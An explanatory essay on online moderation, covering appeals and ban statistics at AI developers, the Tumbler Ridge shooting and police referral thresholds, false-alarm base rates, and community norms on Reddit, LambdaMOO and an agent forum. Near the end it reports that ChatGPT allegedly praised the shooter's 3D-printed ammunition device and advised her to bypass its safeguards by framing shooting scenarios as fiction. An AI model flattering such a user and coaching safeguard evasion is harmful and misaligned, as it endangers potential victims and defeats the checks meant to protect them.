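Many people who break rules don't know that they have. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 users whom Twitter had recently told to delete a tweet that was abusive or hateful or that promoted self-harm. About a third said they had thought the tweet was appropriate, and one in ten said they had lost their temper. Only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone, though few people would admit that in a survey run with Twitter. A quarter said Twitter had no rules about behavior or weren't sure whether it did, even though Twitter had notified everyone surveyed of a violation within the past 30 days.

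Explaining why a post was removed seems to help. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have another post removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a survey, found that people who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

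But Reddit's moderators chose which removals to explain. They may have explained removals more often to people who seemed likely to listen, which would make explanations look more effective than they are.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million moderation messages on Reddit. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but they could backfire after serious ones. Messages from bots were followed by more compliance than messages from people. The study counted users as compliant if they didn't post much less and didn't need frequent moderation afterwards, so compliance isn't a direct measure of good behavior. Bots may also handle more of the simple violations, such as badly formatted titles, which are easier to correct.

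Another theory, procedural justice, holds that people obey authorities who treat them fairly, even when they dislike the decision. The Twitter survey weakly supports this. People who thought Twitter's process was fair were only very slightly less likely to break a rule in the next 90 days (the standardized coefficient was about −0.05, where 0 means no relationship). Everything in the model, including past violations, explained only 3% of the variation in reoffending. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and people Twitter had already suspended couldn't take part. Fair treatment is worth providing for its own sake, but it probably won't greatly reduce abuse.

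### What an appeal can do

An appeal can correct a mistake, and it may also persuade the user that someone is listening. In Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's Wikipedia data, administrators shortened the blocks of about 15% of the users, typically by less than a day. Those users were significantly less likely to offend again, even though the length of a block otherwise made no difference. The researchers suggest that a successful appeal makes the system seem fair. But administrators mostly granted appeals to people who admitted fault and promised to behave, and those people might have reformed anyway.

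Outside review is harder to arrange. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that hear users' complaints against platforms under EU law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, the platform can't or won't supply the content that reviewers need. To allow independent review, an AI company would have to hand over private conversations, which also raises a problem of consent.

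### Bans by AI developers

Anthropic's help page describes a simpler system than YouTube's. The company warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and may ban them for repeated violations. For businesses that use its models through its API, warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account. Banned users can log in to file an appeal. The page doesn't specify how many violations lead to a ban or when a warning expires.

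Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Its earlier reports allow a comparison:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
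| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in the last half-year, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. These increases don't establish that abuse rose sharply or that Anthropic now gets one ban in ten wrong.

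The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, and 96.5% of bans led to no appeal. If every ban without an appeal was correct, Anthropic wrongly banned about 0.4% of the accounts. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it wrongly banned 10.6%, or about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably in between, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but some innocent users give up without appealing. Reviewers can also make mistakes or show mercy to someone who did break a rule, and some appeals from June may have been undecided when Anthropic counted.

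For comparison, *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, shows that Tumblr approved 42% of appeals from its EU users in the second half of 2025. That figure includes appeals over individual posts as well as accounts, so it doesn't mean that Tumblr is four times as careless.

Still, the success rate of appeals more than tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. This could be because a broad sweep caught more innocent people, or because reviewers became more lenient.

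Ban counts are hard to interpret. A spammer who opens 10,000 accounts can add 10,000 bans, while a man who uses one account to terrorize a former partner adds one. The total also rises when a company gains users or improves its detection, even if abuse is no more common than before.

The stated grounds for bans have also changed. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) listed only violations of its usage policy, and it used the same wording for the first half of 2025. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total might now include people whose only offense was signing up from an unsupported country. However, Anthropic doesn't break down bans by reason, and it may have made such bans before it listed them. The new wording can't by itself explain the jump in 2026, because it was already in the previous report.

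OpenAI publishes less comparable data. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI does file moderation data for its EU services, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against a single piece of content. Those suspension figures therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's ban figures.

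### Refusals and memory

A chatbot's refusal is like removing a post without giving a strike. It prevents one harmful answer, but the user can rephrase the request and try again. The man who wants forty threatening messages can make forty attempts, and the last is no riskier for him than the first unless the developer records them against his account. To impose consequences, a developer has to keep that record outside the conversation, as Anthropic's warnings seem to require.

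A penalty works only on someone who remembers the warning and values the account. A banned YouTube creator may lose an audience that took years to build, while someone banned from a free chatbot account loses some old conversations and can easily sign up again. A business that has built a product on a developer's model has much more to lose, and it can also discipline its own customers. Graduated penalties therefore probably transfer best to business accounts and paying subscribers.

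Chatbot users also can't learn from each other's penalties. On Facebook, deleting a comment early in a thread reduced later violations by other participants, perhaps because it kept the argument from escalating. University of Florida researchers found that Reddit users wrote better posts after seeing moderators remove other people's posts. A chatbot conversation has no bystanders, so the developer has to explain the rules to each user separately.

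That makes clear notice more important, and AI developers haven't always given it. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). A silent downgrade, like a hidden comment, may prevent harm, but an honest user can't correct a mistake they don't know about. However, notice also shows determined abusers which requests to disguise.

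Some models can also end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave this ability to two of its Claude models for rare cases in which a user stays abusive or keeps asking for something seriously harmful after several attempts to redirect them. The main reason was concern for the models' possible welfare, not deterring users. Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others, because that person may need help.

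Ending a conversation is a much weaker penalty than a suspension. The user can't continue that chat, but when the feature launched they could immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. This will hardly slow down someone determined to get a harmful answer. It might do more for people who have lost their temper, as one in ten of the rule-breakers in the Twitter survey had, because having to start again gives them a moment to calm down.

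## When a case goes to senior staff or the police

A ban keeps a dangerous person off a service but doesn't stop them from hurting someone elsewhere. Trust and safety teams therefore escalate such cases to senior staff or the police. Few of the cases they handle go beyond the first person who reviews them.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company escalates cases from ChatGPT. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account, using tools such as classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages in context and looks for patterns in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer dismisses the case, acts against the account or passes the case on. In a small number of cases, staff investigate further, assessing the risk against structured criteria,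 and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. If the company concludes that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police.

A company has to settle several things before an urgent case arrives. The first reviewer needs severity levels to know which cases to pass on. Each level needs a deadline, because a warning about an attack planned for tonight is useless on Monday. And somebody must have the authority to decide, including at three in the morning. A small social network might use a scheme like this one, which is invented for illustration:

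| Severity | Example | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An insult | First reviewer | Three days |
| Medium | Repeated messages to someone who has asked the sender to stop | First reviewer, with a supervisor's check | One day |
| High | A home address posted with a suggestion to visit | Threat specialist | One hour |
| Critical | A named target and a plan for tonight | Senior manager on call, who can phone the police | 15 minutes |

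The South Korean lawyer Jung (정, 2026) argues in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* that the company should keep a tamper-proof record of the reasons for each decision and the names of those who approved it. If the company is sued, a court will want to know what it decided after it saw the danger, and why. Even without a lawsuit, managers need to know why reviewers dismissed a case so they can tell whether the threshold was wrong or somebody misapplied it.

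### Reports the law requires and reports it allows

In the United States, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material must report it "as soon as reasonably possible" under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022). The report goes to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse, which passes reports on to the police. PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers*, a summary of the current law, says the duty also covers child sex trafficking and online enticement. It lists fines of up to $850,000 for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report, and up to $1 million for a later failure. But the law doesn't require companies to search for the material.

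Congress has created no equivalent duty to report a planned shooting. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits communications providers from disclosing what their users write. One exception, in the text published by FindLaw, permits but does not require a provider to give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

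The Act may not cover chatbots. In December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling came in a dispute over sealed court records, so the question remains open. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI doesn't need the Act's emergency exception, and the limits on disclosure come from other privacy laws and the company's own promises.

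There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of report differently. An abuse image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, and software can recognize known copies of it, whereas a report about a future shooting is a prediction. Even the child protection law makes reporting optional when a provider learns only that an offense is planned or imminent. Companies can also send abuse reports to NCMEC instead of working out which police force to call, but no such clearinghouse exists for violent threats.

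OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. It also received 28 emergency requests from the authorities for user data. Under OpenAI's policy on these requests (OpenAI, 2026), officials must explain why they have no time to get a warrant or other legal order, and how the data would avert the emergency. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one. These figures exclude cases that OpenAI took to the police on its own initiative, so outsiders can't check how often it does this or whether the number has changed.

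### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for violating the policy but didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

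On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

O'Leary sent the letter sixteen days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

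The old criteria apparently resembled Facebook's early rule on threats, which depended on how many details a post gave. That rule suits public threats, because the person making one usually wants somebody to believe it. But someone planning an attack alone with a chatbot doesn't need to spell out the whole plan. More flexible criteria should catch more of these people, but reviewers will probably agree less often.

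OpenAI's assurance that it would refer the account today is also weaker than it sounds, because everyone now knows what the user went on to do. A better test would be to give reviewers a batch of old, mostly harmless cases without telling them how any ended.

O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so the change may have come before the attack. If it did, OpenAI could have reviewed recent bans for violence under the new criteria, but O'Leary doesn't mention such a review in the letter. Reviewing old cases would be sensible for any company that changes a threshold of this kind, since the people it decided not to report may still be dangerous.

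### What the lawsuits allege

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Families and victims filed seven lawsuits that month. In September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed another 30. The province's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia sued on September 21, seeking money for the recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, as Bot Mutiny reports in *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

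OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the account, that it didn't notify the police, and that Van Rootselaar had a second account. Most of the rest is in dispute. The table draws on what Bot Mutiny and Jung wrote about the lawsuits, The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), and McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026).

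| What plaintiffs allege | How OpenAI responds |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities | The case did not meet the company's threshold |
| Company leaders overruled the safety team. The province names Altman, and other suits say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane had no part in the decision, and investigators don't report to him |
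| The company put its reputation ahead of people's lives | It is "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions don't prioritize safety |
| ChatGPT accepted and reinforced her violent thinking | The First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games |

The first allegation and OpenAI's response to it could both be true, since reviewers can recommend a referral and a manager can decide that the case doesn't qualify for one. The province's claim that leaders overruled staff relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it.

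OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who handled the account worked in California. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing in part that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

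Jung points out that a case falling below a company's own threshold for reporting doesn't settle whether the law required more. Even if OpenAI had a duty to report, the plaintiffs would have to show that a report would have made a difference. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and nobody has yet proved that the police would have prevented it.

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs may show how specific Van Rootselaar's plans were, but they won't show who decided against a referral or why, so the lawsuits will also depend on OpenAI's internal records.

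The case offers little support for the strong claim that AI companies fail because they don't know trust and safety practice. OpenAI already had automated detection, human review and a separate step for deciding whether to contact the police, and its detector flagged the right person. The dispute is over where the company set its threshold and whether its leaders overruled the reviewers.

### Why most alarms are false

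Referring more cases would risk including many innocent people, because attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag people who are not planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and a detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. These figures are all assumptions, and real detectors may do much worse.

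True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alarms: 799,999,900 × 0.0001 ≈ 80,000

Share of alarms that are true: 90 / (90 + 80,000) ≈ 0.11%

So about one flagged user in 890 is planning an attack. If the company sent every flag to the police, the police would investigate tens of thousands of novelists, gamers, people studying history and people who were only upset.

Human review helps a lot. Suppose reviewers refer 90% of the real planners they see and only 1% of the innocent people. That leaves 81 planners and about 800 others, or roughly one planner in every 11 referrals. At 15 minutes a case, the reviews would take about 20,000 hours, a year's work for ten people. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that. If the detector produced as many false alarms every week, though, the company would need more than 500 reviewers.

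Reviewers can recognize a novelist from the earlier chapters in the same account. They can't find the ten planners the detector missed, and in this example they also dismiss nine of those it caught. When two angry people write the same thing and only one will act on it, reviewers can't always tell which. They will also disagree about hard cases, as Willner's colleagues at Facebook did.

Making the detector more sensitive would not be worth the extra false alarms. If it caught 95% of planners but wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, the company would find five more planners and get 720,000 more false alarms.

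This argument is strong against reporting every automated flag, but much weaker against referring someone like Van Rootselaar, whose account had already gone through human review. If two trained reviewers did consider her a credible threat, the odds that she was dangerous were far higher than one in 890. A company could reasonably call the police at odds of one in ten.

The case against a lower threshold for referral is that it could harm people who pose no threat. Armed officers may arrive at the home of somebody who was only venting, and the police may keep a record of the visit. Handing over private conversations could be far more dangerous in a country where the police persecute dissidents or gay people. Al-Sibai reported that people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police.

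Fear of being reported could also make people less safe. Someone with violent thoughts may stop describing them to a chatbot that could have calmed them down, or switch to a model on their own computer, where nobody else will see the conversations. It's hard to know how many people would do this.

Jung explains that under Korean law, a company may face a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. A company that looks for danger may also take on more responsibility than one that never looked. Some companies may decide to detect less if courts punish them for what their detectors find.

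### When users may harm themselves

OpenAI handles suicide and self-harm differently. In 2025 it said it was not referring these cases to the police, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions," as TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* reports. The person in danger is the user, so the model can try to help them directly. A police visit may frighten someone in crisis and discourage them from confiding in anyone again.

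Under the process OpenAI described in April 2026, ChatGPT tries to calm the situation, shows crisis resources for the user's area, and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it directs them to emergency help. These steps depend on the model detecting the danger. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. This is a serious weakness because people in distress may talk for hours. By April 2026, the company said it had improved how ChatGPT recognizes warning signs that build up over time.

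For teenagers, a case may go to a parent instead of an outside authority. Since the fall of 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to their child's. If its automated system and human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents can't read the conversations, and the alert contains only what they need to keep the child safe. This doesn't help teenagers whose parents never link an account, and it could hurt those who are in distress because of a parent.

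In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a trusted contact feature, which would let adults choose someone to be notified if the user seems to need support. This avoids much of the privacy problem because users pick the contact in advance, while they are well. But the people most at risk may have nobody to name, or may never open the settings page.

A policy can separate danger to oneself from danger to others more neatly than a reviewer can. According to Judge Corley's ruling, Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with her mental health, and she killed herself after killing eight other people. If one team handles suicide risk and another handles threats, each may see only part of a case like hers. Someone has to be able to see the whole case, and the rules must specify which protocol takes priority.

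### Whether the model should call for help

In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Ravi Iyer compares a chatbot with a person who is repeatedly asked how to build a bomb. After enough of these questions, he says, "my alarm bells go off," and he would tell somebody who might be able to help. Models don't do that, and he thinks developers could build in more of the instincts that keep people safe. Kevin Frazier, the host, replies that flagging a conversation or notifying someone may be a separate mechanism, though a company could use both.

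Much of what Iyer wants already exists outside the model, in systems like OpenAI's automated flags and human review. The model might still detect things these systems miss, because it has the whole conversation as context and can ask what the user means, while a reviewer can only read the exchange afterward.

Letting a model contact the police directly would be a mistake, at least for now. A person who reports someone to the police usually knows them, and may do it once in a lifetime. A chatbot with 800 million users would make the same judgment about strangers all day, so an error rate that would be excellent in a person could still send the police to thousands of innocent people. The chatbot also can't be sure who is typing, so a malicious user could get the police sent to someone by typing a false confession on their phone.

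A safer version would let the model send a conversation to human reviewers, who could check the rest of the account before acting. They would have more false alarms to read, but a mistaken flag would take a few minutes of their time rather than send the police to an innocent user's home.

A model that can call for help may still go along with the user. Mother Jones, a US magazine, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had 3D-printed as "super cute," and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction. The report on the device relied on unnamed sources. If that account is accurate, the model would probably not have raised an alarm about her. A developer therefore needs a separate detector even if its model can call for help, because flattery or fictional framing that gets a harmful answer out of the model may also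 keep it from detecting the danger.

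## How communities set and keep their own norms

In March 1993, a character named Mr. Bungle sexually assaulted other people's characters in the online community LambdaMOO, which had no explicit rule against it. Only the site's programmers, known as wizards, could delete his account. By then they acted on social matters only when the community as a whole told them to, and nobody had worked out how it would do that.

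Julian Dibbell, then a newcomer to the site, described what followed in The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993). One of the victims asked for Mr. Bungle's account to be deleted, and over the next day as many as 50 users publicly agreed. On the third evening about 30 people met in a virtual room. Some wanted written laws and courts first, while others wanted the wizards back in charge. A few users had argued that people should protect themselves with the "gag" command, which hides another person's text from the user's screen. But gagging Mr. Bungle would only have hidden his text from the victims, while everyone else in the room could still see it. After nearly three hours the meeting broke up without a decision. A wizard who had attended then deleted the account on his own authority.

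When Pavel Curtis, the chief wizard, returned, he built a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. Within eight months, users had a command for ejecting disruptive guests and could take disputes to judges whom both sides accepted. Mr. Bungle had soon come back as "Dr. Jest," apparently by getting a new internet account. A petition to delete him again gathered 52 signatures but had not reached a vote when Dibbell wrote.

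The wizards eventually took back their power to settle social matters. They explained that in three and a half years, nobody had found another way to stop disruptive users from making the wizards' work intolerable. They kept the ballots as a way for users to express opinions.

LambdaMOO had community norms before it had rules. A community norm is a standard of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group recognize and uphold. Nearly everyone agreed that Mr. Bungle had done something terrible, but they had no accepted way to act on that agreement.

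### What volunteer moderators do

Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members, watched moderators' private discussions, and compared the written rules with what people did.

Every community had a time or place where moderators relaxed the rules. One Reddit forum banned self-promotion except on "Promo Fridays." A Discord server about UFOs banned personal attacks and spam but had a conflict channel where members could insult each other for hours. Moderators tolerated the insults because the channel kept arguments out of the rest of the server, but they still removed racist slurs and bullying.

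Moderators also spent a lot of time coaching people who meant well. When a longtime member of a small Discord server posted a petition, which the rules didn't allow, a moderator removed it and explained the rule in a public comment. Later that day he muted two members who were fighting and wrote to each of them privately. In a subreddit that had grown from 15 million to 20 million members in about a month, moderators pinned explanations of the norms and let only established members comment on some posts.

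A central rulebook could include Promo Fridays as an exception, but it would be harder to write a central rule for the phrase "snitches get stitches," which one moderator removed from a heated thread. The moderator didn't think the user meant to threaten anyone, but knew that the phrase had started fights there before.

This kind of judgment can go wrong. In a forum about gender, moderators couldn't tell whether a user who wrote "I'm a real woman" was attacking trans women. They found that she was active in anti-trans communities, and removed the comment and the user. Someone who visited those communities to argue with their members might have looked much the same. Abonizio and colleagues also saw two moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Facebook wrote its long rulebook to solve this problem.

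The 33 professionals who took part in workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) listed consistency and attention to context among the qualities of good moderation, along with transparency and accountability. Blackwell argues that companies looking for universal rules end up with vague policies that favor Western assumptions. A volunteer who moderates one community can pay more attention to context, but members may get less consistent decisions.

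The study of 13 communities shows how moderators work, but it doesn't show that flexible rules make a community healthier, because it had no comparison group. Some of the researchers work for Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes moderation tools.

### Posting the rules in r/science

There is better evidence on whether telling newcomers the norms helps. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a 29-day randomized experiment that Matias ran with the moderators of r/science, a subreddit that had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions of journal articles, which drew 18,264 comments from newcomers.

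In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, some discussions had a message pinned at the top. It contained a welcome, a warning that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice, and a note that the forum's 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had the message. This mattered because the experiment measured bad behavior by what they removed.

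Without the message, a newcomer's comment had about a 52.5% chance of following the rules. The message raised this by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average, so strict rules evidently didn't deter newcomers.

But the message probably also gave the moderators more work. Suppose a discussion would normally attract 100 newcomer comments, and both averages apply to it:

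Without the message: 100 comments, about 52 acceptable and 48 removed

With the message: 170 comments, about 103 acceptable and 67 removed

The forum would get nearly twice as many acceptable comments from newcomers, but moderators would have to remove about 40% more. Matias accepts that total removals may have risen. He also couldn't tell whether the message improved anyone's behavior or attracted people who would have behaved well anyway.

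The message announced enforcement as well as a norm, so newcomers may have been responding to the 1,200 moderators. Reminders without enforcement look weaker. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people a simulated social media feed and tested seven kinds of opening message, three of them about norms. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful posts. The two results don't contradict each other, because engaging with a post on a simulated feed is different from writing a comment in a real forum. A message may work best when it gives specific local rules that somebody enforces.

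### Shared and local norms on Reddit

Moderators in different communities agree on some norms but not others. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. They trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's removals, then ran every removed comment through all 100 classifiers to predict which other subreddits would have removed it.

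| How widely moderators enforce the norm | Examples of what they remove |
|---|---|
| Across most of the 100 subreddits | Racist, homophobic and misogynistic slurs; personal attacks; criticism of moderators |
| In some groups of subreddits | Personal anecdotes; comments that only say thanks; hostility toward immigrants |
| In a single subreddit | On r/AskScience, using high-school science to explain new discoveries |

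*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) explains that, for the first row, at least 85 of the 100 classifiers had to predict a removal. The classifiers were fairly weak. Their average F1 was 0.71 on test sets in which half the comments had been removed, and a program that flagged every comment would have scored 0.67. Agreement among 85 of them is stronger evidence than any one prediction, but they may agree most easily on comments with obvious words, such as slurs.

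Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the widely shared norms could be sensible defaults for new communities, but recognize that some are problematic. A rule against criticizing moderators may be common only because moderators decide what to remove.

Local norms can also be abusive. One of the 100 subreddits was r/Incels, a forum for men who resented women for not having sex with them. When the researchers grouped subreddits by what their moderators would remove, r/Incels was in the same group as r/LifeProTips and r/explainlikeimfive. The method inferred norms only from removed comments, so it could miss hatred that moderators allowed.

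In *Incels on Reddit*, Gillett and Suzor (2021) note that Reddit has long hosted communities that encourage white supremacy or violence against women, and that critics fault it for not adequately enforcing its site-wide rules. In a community like that, a patient moderator who welcomes newcomers and shows them how to behave will make things worse. A platform needs some rules that no community can waive, even if it leaves other rules to volunteers.

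### Who could set local rules for a model

Reddit's policies apply across the site, and many subreddits add their own rules. AI developers have a similar arrangement with the businesses that build on their models. A homework service might forbid swearing, while a site for crime writers might ask for more gore than the model would normally produce.

A business that deploys an AI model knows its users better than the model's developer does, but the instructions it writes for the model are still a company's rules. Customers usually can't read those instructions, let alone vote on them, so the arrangement is closer to eBay's central control than to LambdaMOO, where users voted on rules.

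Another option is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. This gave people outside the company some influence over the model's values. But the participants weren't a community that had to apply the principles to its own disputes and live with the outcomes. A single constitution based on a national vote also can't give a UFO server and a grief support group different norms.

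A community could instead write its own policy and give it to a model as a prompt. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard is designed to read a written policy, decide whether a post breaks it, and explain the decision. Neumann and colleagues argue that communities could lose something even if a model applies their policy accurately.

If volunteers no longer see how their rules work in practice, the rules may fall behind changes in the community. Moderators may also keep a model's prompt secret so that people can't get around it, which leaves members subject to instructions they can't read. If moderators reword the rules to suit a model, the community's norms may begin to change whenever the model does.

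The study of 13 communities offers some support for these worries. A model that applied the UFO server's posted rules literally would have deleted much of the conflict channel. One extra sentence could fix that, but it's harder to write down everything a moderator knows about which phrases start fights.

A volunteer moderator who spends the evening deleting spam learns little from it and has less time for coaching. At a workshop held by Abonizio and colleagues, moderators became less wary of an AI tool once they could edit its rules and see what changed. One moderator, whose community was in a disaster-prone area, wanted AI as a backup for when a hurricane knocked the whole moderation team offline. It seems sensible to let a model handle obvious violations and surges, as long as people keep the hard cases and the coaching.

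If communities can write the policy, abusive communities can too. A forum that organizes harassment could tell a model to remove every post that objects to the harassment, and the model might do this faster than any volunteer. Jigsaw offered its tool to professional trust and safety teams rather than volunteer moderators because of concerns about misuse. That reduces the risk but keeps the tool from many of the people it was designed for. A developer that runs the model itself can refuse to apply an abusive policy, but it has much less control once a community has downloaded the weights.

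### Norms without an audience

Community norms have a hard time working in a chatbot conversation because there are no bystanders. Matias describes social norms as beliefs about what other people consider acceptable, and says people pay more attention to some groups than others. A chatbot can explain why it won't write forty threatening messages, but the user doesn't see anyone else accept that rule.

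When Dibbell wandered into the meeting about Mr. Bungle, he couldn't quite take the assault seriously. He changed his mind after reading the debate and getting to know some of the victims and witnesses. By contrast, a chatbot user who thinks a harassment campaign is a joke will not meet the target or anybody who is angry about it.

One advantage of privacy is that a user who types fantasies like Mr. Bungle's to a chatbot has no audience to shock, whereas Mr. Bungle began his attack in LambdaMOO's most crowded room. That advantage is lost if the user posts the chatbot's answers elsewhere.

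Community norm-setting is a better fit for chatbots in group conversations than for chatbots in private ones. If a model answers questions in a Discord channel, members can see what it refuses, disagree with it, and ask the moderators to change its instructions.

### AI agents that share a forum

AI agents, systems that can act with little supervision, now have their own forums. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, resembles Reddit except that only agents can post. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about a million posts and three million comments from 148,000 agents in Moltbook's first month.

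One study grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether each group showed a clear norm. The model found at least one norm in 130 of the communities. But similar posts aren't necessarily evidence of a norm, since AI agents built on the same models may write alike without expecting anything of each other.

A spam outbreak on February 9 provides a better test. Agents published more than 356,000 posts that day to mint a digital token, 96% of all posts. In 160 communities that had nothing to do with tokens, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the spam. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some from communities the spam had not reached.

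The complaints do look like agents objecting to a violation, but the site had about 600,000 token posts over the month, or nearly 2,000 for each complaint. The models behind these agents were also trained on human writing, which includes plenty of complaints about spam. And agents rarely had real discussions. Almost two-thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations reached a reply to a reply.

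Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments and found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. They classified posts and replies by keyword, counting a post as instructional if it used a word like "should" and a reply as cautionary if it used one like "risky." Agents discussing a command may use such words without trying to correct anyone.

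Neither result shows that criticism works. To find out, researchers would need to compare the later posts of agents that received warnings with those of similar agents that didn't.

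## Users who adapt to get around the rules
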